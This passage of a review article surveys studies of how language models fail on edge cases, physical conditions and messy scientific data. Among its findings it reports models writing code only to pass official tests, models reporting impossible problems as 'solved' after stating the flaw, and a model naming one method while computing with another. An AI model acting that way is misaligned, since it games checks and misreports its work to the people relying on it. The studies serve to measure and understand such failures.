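or 95 per cent. In reality eight sets still caught only 15 drafts. The others broke rules that the test writer never thought to check, such as the treatment of leading zeros in an internet address. Tests written from the specification caught all 29 in one attempt.

A model can help write the specification, but only up to a point. When Sonnet derived the rules from the request alone, tests based on its rules caught 47 per cent of the bugs. For the clamp task, it wrote one rule for equal limits, which cause no trouble, and none for reversed limits. Telling it to concentrate on errors and boundaries raised the rate to 100 per cent, but the tests then rejected correct code in a third of the checks. In one case, Sonnet decided that lower-case Roman numerals were invalid, but the true specification accepts them. Sonnet could list the unusual inputs, but it had to guess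 what the requester wanted.

### How firm the comparison is

The weakest number in the table is the 18 for edge-case tests. In a later run through Microsoft's Copilot service, the same model caught all 30 with the same kind of instruction and the same drafts. The reason is unclear. Opus 4.8 caught half on the same service. A simple reminder to test edge cases may work better than the main experiment suggests, at least for omissions as basic as reversed limits.

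The advantage of giving the test writer a specification is more certain when the rules are obscure. Sonnet also wrote tests in Copilot for the tasks based on published standards. Its tests caught 32 per cent of the bugs when it was given the reminder and all of them when it was given the rules.

There are few tasks, and drafts of the same task tend to fail together, so the fairest comparison counts each task once. Tests based on the rules led to more correct code on nine of the 18 tasks and the same amount on the other nine. If neither method were better, there would be a 1 in 2⁹ (1 in 512) chance of all nine differences favouring the rules. On the eight core tasks alone, the evidence falls just short of statistical significance.

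### Tests that reject correct code

A test can also be wrong. On three tasks with less obvious rules, the edge-case tests rejected correct code in 33 per cent of checks, while the tests from the specification never did. One of these tasks converts a positive whole number into the letters that label a spreadsheet column, so that 1 becomes A and 27 becomes AA. Three independent sets of edge-case tests required an error for 0, but the reference program returns an empty string.

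Such mistakes do damage when a model repairs its code to pass the tests. Another task converts a number of seconds into text, and its specification requires leaving out units that are zero, so an hour should be "1h". The edge-case tests required "1h 0m 0s". None of the drafts was correct after repair with those tests, but all of them were correct after repair with tests from the specification.

False alarms also make a high catch rate hard to interpret, since tests that reject every program will catch every bug. When given the edge-case instruction, the older GPT-4o-mini wrote tests that caught 73 per cent of the wrong drafts, more than Opus 4.8's tests did, but they also rejected 89 per cent of the correct ones, while Opus's rejected none. The property-based tests did almost as well as the specification, but two of 15 sets enforced a made-up rule and rejected the reference program because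 it read "IIII" as 4.

A test writer that sees the code is also likely to assume that the code's behaviour is intended. Sonnet's edge-case tests caught 7 of 24 wrong drafts when it couldn't see the code and none when it could. Tests from the specification caught all 24 either way, but they cover only what the specification contains. When the researchers deleted the rules about invalid input, the number caught fell from 30 to 6. For research code, where nobody may know the right output, a list of input rules can supply only some of the tests.

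### Other companies' models and real libraries

Models from other companies show the same pattern as Claude. On 12 of the tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.3-codex wrote wrong code half the time and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash did so two-thirds of the time. Each model then wrote its own tests and repaired its own code. With the edge-case instruction, both ended with 72 per cent of drafts correct. With the specification, GPT-5.3-codex reached 100 per cent and Gemini 92 per cent.

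Haeri and Ghelichi wrote both the tasks and the rules, so they could have chosen rules that suited their argument. To guard against this, they also asked models to recreate functions from established software libraries and judged the results against the real functions.

| Source of the functions | Wrong drafts | Caught by edge-case tests | Caught by tests from the specification |
|---|---|---|---|
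| Python's standard library | 47% | 83% | 100% |
| Transformers and NLTK (language processing) | 36% | 40% | 90% |
| Packaging (software version numbers) | 88% | 100% | 100% |

The edge-case tests scored perfectly on the Packaging functions only because they rejected every draft, including the two correct ones. On the standard library, they rejected correct code in 68 per cent of checks. Tests from the specification rejected no correct code on any of the three.

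The requests for the standard library functions described each function briefly under a neutral name. When an earlier version of the requests gave the real names, the models reproduced the functions almost perfectly. They evidently knew enough to write the code correctly, including its unusual cases, but they couldn't tell from the shorter description which of many possible functions the user wanted.

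### A failure of the model or of the request

The less a request implies a rule, the less a model can be faulted for breaking it. Some of Haeri and Ghelichi's rules are close to arbitrary. Given zero, their money function must raise an error, while their spreadsheet function must return empty text. A programmer who always handles invalid input the same way would get one of them wrong.

Other rules follow from the purpose of the program. Reversed limits almost certainly mean the caller made a mistake, and a function that divides money shouldn't lose any. A careful programmer might well add those checks without being told, but the experiment includes no human programmers, so it can't show how many would.

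The failed tests gave the models enough information to correct all 30 core drafts, which shows they could write the missing checks once they knew what was required. Haeri and Ghelichi didn't run the most direct control, which would be to give the full specification to the model that writes the code. Missing information still explains their results much better than a general inability to handle edge cases. It doesn't explain the errors on RADAR's damaged tables, where models chose wrong repairs despite detailed instructions.

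More effort by the model helps somewhat. Every draft was a single quick attempt without extended reasoning, which is not how people use a coding agent on important work. When the models reread and revised their code without tests, Haiku broke three correct functions and fixed none, Sonnet fixed three, and Opus made no difference overall. GPT-5.3-codex raised its share of correct programs from 50 to 72 per cent when it listed the requirements, wrote its own tests and revised both code and tests, but it reached the same level with the edge-case instruction alone.

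A programmer can also ask what the user wants or state an assumption. Opus 4.8 stated one in its function for expanding ranges such as "2-5", noting that the code didn't handle negative bounds. Such a note would let a user correct the problem in a minute, but it earns no credit in hidden tests.

Some newer benchmarks directly measure the ability to ask for missing information. *ClarEval* (2026) removes details from HumanEval problems to see whether agents ask for them. *AM-Bench* (2026) runs the same task with complete and incomplete instructions, and waiting for an answer can count as the right response. *SWE-Clar* (2026), which covers recent models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, scores clarification separately from the finished software.

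Haeri and Ghelichi say they needed requests with gaps to produce these bugs. They took the rules from published standards and real libraries rather than inventing convenient ones, but they still chose what each request would leave out. Their failure rates describe what happens when a request omits a rule that matters. Their experiment wasn't designed to measure how often scientists' requests do this, so the size of the problem in practice remains unknown.

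### Where edge-case errors appear in other benchmarks

If missing information causes most edge-case errors, those errors should be rare in programming competitions, where the problem normally states the permitted range of every input. Sharifloo, Heydari and colleagues provide a rough check in *Where Do LLMs Still Struggle?* (2025). They ran six models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, on 865 tasks from four benchmarks and examined the 114 tasks that all six failed.

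| Benchmark | Type of task | Tasks | Failed by all six models | With edge-case errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | Short functions | 164 | 1 | 0 |
| MBPP | Short functions | 378 | 2 | 1 |
| LiveCodeBench | Competition problems | 175 | 35 | 1 |
| BigCodeBench-Hard | Functions that use software libraries | 148 | 76 | 27 |

Nearly all the edge-case errors come from BigCodeBench-Hard, where many requests are vague but the tests require specific behaviour. For example, one task asks for a program that converts the files in a folder, and every model's code ignored the subfolders that the tests included. Only one edge-case error comes from the competition problems. In 31 of the 35 competition problems that every model failed, the algorithm was flawed or incomplete.

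The more capable model doesn't always do better on such tasks. Claude Sonnet 4 failed the fewest LiveCodeBench problems of the six models, but on BigCodeBench-Hard it failed 109 tasks, while the weaker Llama 3.3 failed 101. In one task that involved a range of network addresses, Claude skipped two that networks conventionally reserve. Llama included every address, as the request literally said, and passed. As with the empty list in the money task, Claude's code follows a sensible convention that doesn't match the tests.

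These counts are weak evidence at best. The four benchmarks differ in much more than how complete their instructions are, a task can have several types of error, and the analysis leaves out edge cases that only some of the models missed. The models are also well over a year old.

Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined the role of missing information more directly in *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues*. They studied 243 failed attempts by Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 to fix reported problems in real software. In 40 of them (16.5 per cent), the fix was reasonable but did not meet a hidden or overly rigid requirement in the tests. In one case, the report described a crash with one type of error, which the models fixed, but the tests also covered a second type that the report never mentioned.

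Jiang and colleagues then added a warning that reports can be incomplete and that hidden tests often go beyond them. The warning didn't name the second error, but all three models now handled both. As with hazards in data files, a general prompt was enough to bring out an ability the models already had. But this explains only a minority of the failures, since misunderstandings of the problem and incomplete or badly chosen fixes were each more common.

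Agents also break rules that the request does contain, especially in longer tasks. *TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) audited 4,487 solutions that had passed the official tests of five coding benchmarks, from models including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. An AI agent looked for requirements that each solution might violate and wrote new tests for them. A test counted only if the benchmark's reference solution passed it and a second agent confirmed that the request called for the behaviour being tested. By this standard, 34.4 per cent of the solutions were wrong.

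One of the tasks was to let a programming language assign values to a list in steps, including backwards. An agent's code worked when the new values came from a separate list, but failed when a list was assigned to itself in reverse. If the list is 10, 20, 30, the code first copies 10 into the last place, which erases the 30, and ends with 10, 20, 10 instead of 30, 20, 10. The input is valid and the request covers it, but the program gives no error.

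Yao and colleagues try to separate such bugs from gaps in the request. When agents' code couldn't write to a file with a colon in its name, they blamed the request because it hadn't made that case clear, and noted that many agents had failed the same way. In Haeri and Ghelichi's experiment, every draft failed the same five core tasks, which by similar reasoning looks more like the result of incomplete requests than of careless programming. The 34.4 per cent excludes these gaps but includes every other kind of violation, such as code written only to pass the official tests, so edge cases account for only part of it.

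## Physical conditions that rule out the standard method

Sometimes the data and the request are sound, but a stated physical condition makes the usual formula wrong. Suppose two balls, each 4 centimetres across, rest on a frictionless table at latitude 43° north with their centres 8 centimetres apart. Someone pushes them straight at each other at equal speeds. The Earth's rotation makes both balls veer to the right, so they miss each other if they move slowly enough. The problem is to find the speed at which they only just miss.

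The standard method assumes that the balls veer only slightly on their way to the midpoint. If S is the distance between the centres, d is the diameter of a ball and f is the strength of the turning effect at that latitude, the speed is

v = fS² / 4d.

At such low speeds, however, the balls take more than two and a half hours to pass each other, and their paths turn by over 50 degrees in that time. Seen from one ball, the other moves along part of a circle, and the closest it comes is √(S² + (2v/f)²) − 2v/f. Setting that distance equal to d gives the correct formula:

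v = f(S² − d²) / 4d.

The standard formula gives a speed that is 33 per cent too high. If the balls had started 10 metres apart, the two formulas would have agreed to within 0.002 per cent, so the standard method fails here only because of the starting distance.

The problem comes from AtmosCoder-Bench, an atmospheric science benchmark introduced in August 2026 in *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science*. Its developers tested five models on the problem, four of them both with and without extended reasoning, and ran each of the nine combinations three times. Of the 27 attempts, 18 returned the incorrect value from the standard formula and only five were right.

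### Textbook problems with one condition changed

AtmosCoder-Bench contains 436 problems from 13 textbooks. For each problem, a model writes a Python function that computes the answer. The grader runs the function and accepts any number within 5 per cent of the reference answer. If the code doesn't run, the model gets the error message and can try again, up to five times in all, but it can't retry after a wrong number. GPT-5.5 with reasoning scored 97.6 per cent, and the weakest general-purpose model, Qwen-2.5-72B, scored 41.1 per cent.

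The researchers then wrote 67 "traps", including the one about the balls. Each trap changes one condition in a textbook problem so that the original method no longer works. They recorded in advance the wrong answer the original method would give. This answer is always at least 13 per cent off, so a model that uses the original method can't pass by luck. The original problem is the control, which makes this a paired comparison.

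| Model | Originals solved (%) | Traps solved (%) | Traps failed after solving the original (%) | Failures expected on a simple repeat (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 with reasoning | 98.0 | 96.0 | 3 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro with reasoning | 97.0 | 96.5 | 3 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 90.5 | 88.6 | 7 | 3 |
| Qwen-3.6-27B | 83.1 | 73.1 | 21 | 9 |
| Qwen-3.5-9B with reasoning | 85.1 | 64.7 | 29 | 8 |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 66.7 | 57.2 | 36 | 19 |

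The last column roughly estimates how often a model would fail the original problem on a second attempt after solving it once. The estimate is based on the models' three attempts at each of the 436 problems. GPT-5.5 with reasoning had mixed results on 4.8 per cent of them, which implies a 1.6 per cent chance of failing a problem it had just solved, so chance could explain about half of its 3-point gap. The smaller Qwen models fail far more traps than chance would explain, so the changed conditions clearly mislead them.

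The way the researchers chose the traps, however, tends to understate the gap. GPT-5.5 proposed 62 of the 67 traps, and the researchers kept a trap only if at least one leading model could solve it. This rule excluded any trap that defeated all the leading models, so the researchers treat the small gap for those models as a lower bound.

The hardest traps push an approximation beyond the range where it holds, as in the problem with the balls. Across all the models, 42 per cent of attempts at these traps succeeded. The rate was 63 per cent for traps that depend on a geometric detail and between 78 and 87 per cent for the other four types, which include reversed directions and confusion between similar quantities. One of the direction traps changes "an east wind", which blows from the east, to "an eastward wind", which blows towards it. In eight of 27 attempts, the model kept the old sign and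 reported warming instead of cooling.

### How few errors the best models make

The researchers conclude that leading models are limited by professional judgement, because they fall back on a familiar method when the stated conditions exclude it. This error is well documented in the weaker models, but the evidence is thin for the strongest model tested, GPT-5.5 with reasoning. It scored 97.6 per cent, or about ten wrong answers in each run of 436 problems, and failed roughly three traps per run. Only about two problems were missed in all three runs.

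To find out what limits the models, the researchers started from the problems with the lowest pass rates and discarded any whose wording, answer key or grading could be at fault. Three problems remained, each with 48 attempts, three from each of 16 combinations of model and reasoning setting.

The first problem is to calculate how much the Earth's rotation changes the effective force of gravity. In 27 attempts, the model treated the planet as a rigid sphere and got exactly half the right answer, which is a clear case of reversion. In the second, about water vapour in the air, the model dropped a term from a formula in 21 attempts, which made its answer 5.5 per cent too low, just outside the permitted 5 per cent. The researchers had excluded another problem because its typical error of 6.5 per cent was too close to the limit, so by their own standard this one is doubtful too. In the third,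 a long calculation about cloud droplets, the wrong answers spanned 40 orders of magnitude, which suggests many different mistakes rather than the same one repeated.

GPT-5.5 with reasoning solved the first two problems in every run, so those problems can't explain its remaining errors, and the general claim about leading models rests mainly on a few traps.

In the paper's most striking example, models had to calculate how far downwind people could smell a chemical from a chimney on a "totally overcast night", using Turner's dispersion coefficients. GPT-5.5 named Turner's coefficients but calculated with Briggs's. Both sets approximate the same published charts, which weakens the example, so the researchers left the problem out of their statistics. The false label is still a fault, because a reader who checked only the description would think the model had followed the instructions. DeepSeek-V4-pro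 made a clearer mistake. It treated the air as stable because it was night, although thick cloud keeps the ground from cooling and makes the air neutral.

### New numbers, new wording and memorised methods

The same study contains good evidence against the simplest explanation for high scores, that models have memorised the answers. The researchers wrote five versions of 346 problems with new numbers, and five versions of all 436 with new wording. If a model had only memorised an answer, it would fail when the numbers changed. GPT-5.5 with reasoning fell from 99.4 to 98.0 per cent with new numbers and from 98.6 to 96.8 per cent with new wording. After correcting for the number of models tested, no model's drop was statistically significant, and some models did slightly better on the new versions.

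The experiment couldn't reliably detect drops below about two points, so it could still have missed a small effect. A few results also suggest that models had memorised answers. In one problem the right answer changed from 680.5 to 741.3, and 12 models still returned the old number. The researchers flagged 12 problems in which at least two models returned the old answer, but removing all the suspect problems hardly changed the results.

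A model could still pass the new versions by using a memorised method. Every problem began in a textbook, and the new versions keep its structure, so a model that had learned the worked solution could put in the new numbers. Only the traps require a different method. A model that has learned each method well but not when to stop using it should score high on the new versions and low on the traps. The small Qwen models fit this pattern, while GPT-5.5 with reasoning mostly doesn't. It is still unknown how any of them would do on a problem that has never appeared in a textbook. Problems with several defensible answers are also common in research, but the developers removed such problems.

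### Missing knowledge or an ignored condition

A model may use the wrong method because it doesn't know the right one, or because it overlooks the condition that requires it. Supplying the right formula helps in the first case but may not help in the second.

AtmosCoder-Bench also measures how much models depend on supplied knowledge. The developers took 169 textbook problems and removed the formulas or constants that an expert would be expected to know. GPT-5.5 without reasoning then scored 1.8 points lower, while Qwen-3.5-9B scored 18.5 points lower. Missing knowledge therefore accounts for many of the smaller Qwen model's errors on these problems but few of GPT-5.5's.

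Some programs show that the model had read the condition but still used the standard method. In one trap, the model is given the wind at latitude 80° north and must compute its divergence, the rate at which air spreads out. On a flat surface, the divergence is the sum of two gradients, which are 5 and −5 here, so the answer is zero. On a sphere, the formula has a third term, −V tan φ / R, where V is the northward wind, φ the latitude and R the Earth's radius. This term is large near the pole, and the right answer is −17.8. DeepSeek-V4-flash wrote a program that listed the latitude and the radius among its inputs, with a note that they were "not needed", and returned zero. Twelve of the 27 attempts gave the full set of flat-surface answers.

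In another trap, GPT-5.5 correctly described a heat flux in a comment as an average over a layer of air. The next step needed the flux at the surface, which was twice as large, but the program used the average and returned 2.80 metres per second instead of 3.53. Models made a similar substitution in SciCode, a benchmark of research coding tasks, when they replaced an equation given in one problem with the textbook version.

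### Finite element programs

Simulation code is a harder test than textbook problems. The finite element method calculates how an object bends or vibrates by dividing it into small pieces, approximating the motion within each piece and solving for all of them together. In *Scientific coding with large language models*, Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026) gave 15 models 17 finite element coding tasks, with five attempts at each. The instructions specified the physics, the numerical method and the boundary conditions, such as which points of the object are clamped. A program passed if its output matched a reference program's on a fixed set of inputs.

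Claude Fable 5.1 did best, with 87.1 per cent of its programs correct without being able to run them first. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon both reached 82.4 per cent, and the weakest model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, reached 32.9 per cent. The hardest task, with only 4 successes in 75 attempts, was to write the Specht shape functions, which describe how a triangular piece of a thin plate bends.

Three versions of a related task show how much that one piece of knowledge matters. All three require a program that calculates how a whole plate bends, but each version supplies a different amount of finished code.

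| Code supplied with the task | Correct programs, of 75 |
|---|---|
| All five supporting functions | 73 |
| The shape functions only | 53 |
| None | 6 |

When the models were given the shape functions, most attempts succeeded, even though the models still had to write the other four supporting functions. The physical problem and its boundary conditions stayed the same, so the failures in the last row come mostly from models writing a specialised formula incorrectly, not from ignoring the stated conditions.

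Hamdi and colleagues don't report a separate score for boundary conditions, but one of their examples involves a physical boundary. If every point on the edge of an object moves by the same amount, the inside should move by that amount too. In a program written by Fable 5.1, a point inside moved by the wrong amount. The boundary code was correct, but a derivative in the shape functions was wrong. The program had already passed a check in which it reproduced a known solution for a simple, uniform deformation almost perfectly.

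Being able to run code helped some models more than others. Averaged over the tasks, Claude Opus 5, working as an agent, had a 96.5 per cent chance of producing at least one correct program in three attempts and a 77.1 per cent chance of getting all three right. The second figure matters more to a researcher who runs the agent once and has no reference program.

Agents also tended to test their programs under overly simple conditions. GPT-5.6 Sol tested a vibration program only on a perfect cube, and the program then failed on a distorted grid. Agents submitted 249 wrong programs. In 73.1 per cent of these cases, their tests left out relevant shapes, loads or outputs, and in 70.3 per cent, they relied on general checks, such as symmetry, that a wrong program can also pass. In 28.5 per cent, the test and the program contained the same mistake. Other language models assigned these categories,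 so the exact shares are uncertain.

The best results came from having GPT-6 Astra write the code and Fable 5.1 write tests from the task description without seeing the code. Together, they had an 88.8 per cent chance of producing three correct programs in a row, compared with 68.8 per cent for Astra and 79.4 per cent for Fable when each worked alone in a single pass. The paired models could also run and revise code, so the second model may account for only part of the improvement.

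### Generic values in simulations of atoms

LAMMPS, a widely used program for simulating the motion of atoms, has its own command language. Holbrook, Verduzco and Strachan (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-generated code for domain-specific languages*, asked eight models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, to write LAMMPS scripts for three simulations. Each model wrote ten scripts per simulation without running them. Of the 80 scripts for each simulation, 58 were fully correct for a block of aluminium at room temperature, 23 for melting nickel, and 1 for one block of niobium hitting another at 2 kilometres per second. Experts checked the scripts from the five older models, but those from the three newer ones were only checked automatically.

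Models often filled gaps with generic values. To build a crystal, a script needs the lattice constant, the spacing at which the pattern of atoms repeats. Many scripts set it to 1 ångström (a ten-billionth of a metre), but the true value for niobium is about 3.3 ångströms. Packing the atoms so tightly makes the simulation physically meaningless.

This error looks like missing knowledge, but the instructions contributed to it. None of the three requests gave a lattice constant, and the general instructions told models not to assume any values beyond those in the description, so a model that followed them literally had no acceptable value to enter. A human expert would look up the number anyway, and a model probably should too, but the error isn't evidence that models disregard stated conditions.

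The mistakes with the impact speed are easier to blame on the models, because the request did state the speed. Many scripts set it to 2000, as if LAMMPS read the value in metres per second. These simulations use ångströms per picosecond, so the correct value is 20. At 2000, the blocks would collide a hundred times too fast, with ten thousand times the intended kinetic energy.

The niobium task also requires "free boundaries" in the direction of the impact, so that material can fly off. Two LAMMPS boundary settings fit this description. One keeps the edges of the simulated region fixed, so the script has to leave enough empty space for fast atoms. The other moves the edges to follow the atoms. Both are valid commands, and the right choice depends on what happens later in the simulation. Claude Opus 4.7 passed the automatic check with all 20 of its scripts for the first two simulations, but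 with none for the third. Its failures included wrong boundary conditions and wrongly defined regions, which made the program simulate the wrong system or stop after a few steps.

The fall from 58 correct scripts to 1 can't be attributed to boundaries alone, because the niobium task also needs two blocks of the right size, a gap between them, several unit conversions and a longer sequence of commands. A mistake in any of these makes the script wrong.

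Holbrook and colleagues also gave two models, working as agents, a tool that checks a script's syntax and runs its first ten steps. Five of the six resulting scripts were correct, including Opus 4.7's script for the impact. In the sixth, Claude Sonnet 4.6 multiplied by the lattice constant one time too many and made the niobium system 3.3 times too large in each direction. The script passed every automatic check, and only an expert noticed the mistake. Six scripts are too few to measure how much the tool helps.

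### Noticing an impossible condition and answering anyway

Two studies from October 2026 tested whether newer models notice and act on physical conditions. They involve engineering calculations rather than programming, but the errors are similar. In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, Yang and Wang (2026) first set 52 standard mechanics problems, and 11 of 13 models solved at least 45 of them. They then wrote 25 problems that combine two kinds of behaviour textbooks usually treat separately. In one type, a beam lies on a bed that can push it up but can't pull it down, so part of the beam may lift off. A formula that assumes full contact gives the wrong answer. Scores on the 25 problems ranged from 0 to 25, and most wrong answers from mid-ranking models matched a recognisable textbook shortcut. Seven of the 14 models solved at least 22, so the best models no longer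 typically revert to the standard method, at least on problems like these.

Yang and Wang also made 30 problems impossible by changing one value or assumption. In one, the left end of the beam must lift off by about 3.5 millimetres, but the problem gives a gauge reading of downward movement. The models could answer "solved" or "cannot solve" and had no warning that a problem might be flawed. GPT-6 Astra rejected all 30, and Claude Sonnet 5 rejected three. On the beam problem, Sonnet 5 took the gauge reading as proof that the beam had stayed in contact. Claude Fable 5.1 pointed out the contradiction, then ignored the gauge, solved the corrected problem and reported the original as "solved". Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5 together failed to reject the impossible problem in 12 of 90 replies, though they had stated the flaw in all 12.

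Someone reading Fable's reply would learn about the contradiction, and might even prefer an answer to a refusal, but a program that checks only for the word "solved" would pass the result on.

The follow-up study more cleanly separates whether models can calculate a limit from whether they act on it. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits*, described steel beams under loads at known distances above or below the point of collapse. In separate questions, they asked the models to calculate the collapse load. Opus 5 did so correctly for all ten designs, with errors far smaller than the overloads. It nevertheless accepted 19 of 20 beams loaded beyond collapse, some by 30 per cent. In one of these replies, it stated that the load exceeded the limit and still reported the problem as solved.

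The form of the question explains some of this. Each problem asked for four quantities, three of which still have valid answers beyond collapse, but the model had to give a single verdict on all four. The problem also didn't specify which of two beam sections set the strength at the middle support, and if it was the stronger one, the beam could carry many of the overloads. Even when told which section to use, Opus 5 accepted 16 of 20 overloads.

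They then wrote new designs with the rule included and asked only whether the beam could carry the load. Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash rejected every impossible beam and accepted every valid one, including beams they had got wrong when asked for a full answer. Both models could judge the condition correctly but didn't apply that judgement when giving a full answer. Two newer models, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, had rejected every impossible design in the main experiment without the separate question.

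## Masks, fill values and undocumented formats in scientific files

A program can get a wrong answer from a scientific file even when every number in it is right, because it also has to know which numbers to use, how to weight them and what each column means. Much of that information is in a separate file, a manual or the memory of the people who made the data. Kuznetsov and colleagues, who build agents for climate and environmental archives, list eleven ways an agent can miss this information and still produce a plausible result. Five of them involve masks, fill values and grids.

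| Error | Software that prevents it | Why an agent may make the error anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Fill values counted as measurements | Libraries that use the file's own description to mark missing values | The agent extracts the raw numbers and leaves the description behind |
| Land and ocean averaged together | Masking functions | Nothing checks that the agent has stated which area the average covers |
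| Equal weight for every grid cell | Weighted averages in common climate libraries | The agent has to choose the weighted version |
| Longitude in the wrong convention | cf-xarray, which detects a file's coordinate axes | A misaligned selection can pass through later code without an error |
| Regridding that changes the total | Conservative methods in the library xESMF | Nothing warns an agent that picks another method for rainfall |

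All of this software is optional. An agent that never calls it gets no error message, because code that computes an unweighted average or a badly aligned map still runs.

### How each error gets into a result

A fill value is easy to miss in a large dataset. One 9999.99 in a year of hourly readings that average 400 raises the average only to 401.1, which looks plausible. *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (Khurana, 2026) gives one of the few counts of such errors. On KramaBench, a benchmark of 105 multi-step data tasks from six fields, 18 failures occurred because values like 9999.99 were included in a sum or an average. Khurana eliminated these failures without needing a better model, by adding a cleaning step to the template from which the model writes its code.

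The ocean-grid example at the start showed what happens without a mask or weights, but agents can also use the wrong ones. In one of Kuznetsov and colleagues' sessions, an agent took a land mask from a climate model and applied it to a different dataset, whose coastlines didn't match. The agent acknowledged the shortcut in a code comment. In another session, an agent found the file of cell areas for an ocean model with an irregular mesh, but weighted by the cosine of the latitude instead, which suits only regular grids. The result was acceptable only because this weighting happened to work for that mesh.

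Longitude in data files commonly runs either from −180 to 180 degrees or from 0 to 360, so Chicago is at either −87.6 or 272.4. If a program looks for the cell nearest to −87.6 in a file that starts at 0, it picks a cell at or near 0. It then answers a question about Chicago with the weather of north-eastern Spain, which is on the same latitude. ClimSight, a climate advice system from the same research group, had this fault for about fourteen months, and the fault never caused a crash.

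A language model can also make a wrong result look plausible. For more than two years, a different part of ClimSight swapped latitude and longitude, so it retrieved species lists for the wrong part of the planet. When a user asked about an inland garden and the list included a deep-sea fish, the model explained that the fish "signals proximity to marine systems".

Regridding moves data from one grid to another, usually to compare two datasets. Suppose 12 millimetres of rain fall on one cell in a row of four equal cells, and none on the others. If one large cell replaces all four, it should show 3 millimetres, which is the same amount of water over four times the area. Linear interpolation estimates the value at the centre of the large cell by averaging the two middle cells. This gives 6 millimetres, double the correct amount, if the rain fell on a middle cell, and zero if it fell on an outer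 one. Interpolation is fine for a quick map of temperature but not for a water budget.

### A list of errors without rates

Kuznetsov and colleagues catalogued 28 incidents from four systems that they built between 2023 and 2026. They included an incident if somebody had recorded it or could trace it to a log, and they warn readers not to infer any rates from the counts. Some entries, like the longitude fault, were long-standing bugs in a system's own code rather than choices that an agent made during a task. The catalogue shows that these errors happen in real use and can go unnoticed for a long time, but not how often agents make them.

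For numbers, they cite Zhou and colleagues, who found that on seven hydrology tasks, models writing their own code solved about 5 per cent at the first attempt. The same models solved 82 per cent when they had to use a catalogue of validated tools. The models received the same descriptions of the data in both conditions, and in the river-basin run that left out the land fraction, the script had located the variable for cell area. The agent had the information but didn't act on it. The data was equally messy in both conditions, so the experiment measures the value of good tools, not the effect of messy data.

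TerraBench has 403 tasks on satellite images, gridded fields and other Earth-system data. Agents were much better at choosing the right tool than at getting the right number, and more than 84 per cent of their numerical results fell outside the permitted tolerance. A major cause was that they gave the tools the wrong region, period or settings. There is no version of the tasks on simple data, so we can't tell whether the agents failed more because the data was messy.

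### A file with no column names

One KramaBench task is to calculate the average Kp, an index of disturbance in the Earth's magnetic field, from three files of space-weather data. Each file has 8,760 rows, one for every hour of a year, and no header row.

By default, the pandas function `read_csv` uses the first row of a file as the column names. If the file has no header, that row contains measurements, so the table loses an hour of data and its columns have numbers for names. The names are a much more serious problem than the lost hour, because the next step has to join the files on a shared column and the program can no longer identify which column holds the time.

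Joining tables on the wrong column can multiply the rows. A join pairs every row in one table with every row in the other that has the same value in the chosen column. If a program joins two of these files on the hour of the day alone, each 1 a.m. reading matches all 365 of the 1 a.m. readings in the other file, and the result is 365 times too long. The average stays the same if every reading is repeated equally often, but if some values in the chosen column are more common than others, rows with those values are repeated more often and shift the average towards their readings.

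In Khurana's run, the table grew 260-fold without raising an error because the result was still a valid table. The system caught the problem with a rule that issues a warning when a step increases the number of rows more than fivefold. A second rule detected that the share of empty values in the join column had risen by 45 percentage points. The system then rewrote the step with the correct column names and a check for missing headers, and the new version passed.

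Khurana writes that an ordinary coding assistant would have returned the wrong average without detecting the error. That is plausible, but Khurana didn't run one on this task. The system's repair also relied on a built-in hint about astronomy files. In astronomy, writing physics code was a bigger problem than missing headers. With the best of four models, the system solved only two of the 12 tasks, and Khurana attributes ten failures to physics code that the model couldn't write.

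### Reusing other laboratories' recordings

Neuroscience offers a harder test, because laboratories store their recordings in many different ways. In *Neurodata Without Boredom*, Zhang and Branson (2026) gave agents the data, analysis code and paper from each of eight published studies of brain activity in mice. The agents had to convert the data into a common format for training a decoder, a program that uses the activity of a mouse's neurons to predict what the mouse saw or did. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.4 each made three attempts at every dataset. Their detailed instructions required them to check the data against the paper before writing the conversion program.

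All 48 runs produced a file in the right format, but only 11 passed every automatic check against a reference solution the researchers wrote by hand. The checks compared values such as the number of neurons and the decoder's accuracy. They were sometimes too strict, for example when an agent measured time in seconds and the reference used minutes. They could also miss serious errors. One run averaged the activity over 750-millisecond blocks, which erased much of the detail, and its decoder did better than the reference.

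Two people rated 1,236 decisions. The first judged 159 of them, or 13 per cent, to be wrong or worrying. The two raters agreed 90 per cent of the time on whether a decision was acceptable. Most of the errors were mistakes in scientific interpretation, and very few were programming faults.

| Type of error | Example | Runs affected, of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Discarding over 90 per cent of the neurons from a dataset meant for general use | 3 |
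| Time resolution | Adding up or averaging activity over unsuitable intervals | 2 |
| Processing | Spreading camera data evenly over a recording with missing frames | 2 |
| Assuming | Reading +1 as "right" when the archive uses it for "left" | 3 |
| Misleading name | Taking the side the mouse was told to lick for the side it licked | 4 |
| Misleading name and assuming | Splitting one recording session into several | 6 |

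The missing frames are the closest thing here to the blank cells in RADAR's tables. A camera filmed each mouse in sync with the brain recording but sometimes dropped a frame. The documentation explained how to find the gaps from the timestamps, and four runs did so. The other two stretched the remaining frames evenly over the whole recording, which misaligns the mouse's movements and brain activity. A single dropped frame causes a shift of less than one frame, so the damage depends on how many are missing.

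In the archive of the International Brain Laboratory, a consortium that shares mouse recordings, +1 means that the mouse chose left. In all three runs, Claude assumed the opposite and reversed every label. A decoder can predict reversed labels exactly as well as correct ones, so checking its accuracy would not reveal the error. A researcher who then asked which side of the brain is active before a left turn would identify the wrong side.

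Agents sometimes made errors even when they had the information to avoid them. The last error in the table involves a microscope that records up to eight layers of the brain at once and saves each layer as a separate file. In all six runs, the agent treated each file as its own session, although it had written in its notes that files and sessions were different.

### Long tasks as an alternative explanation

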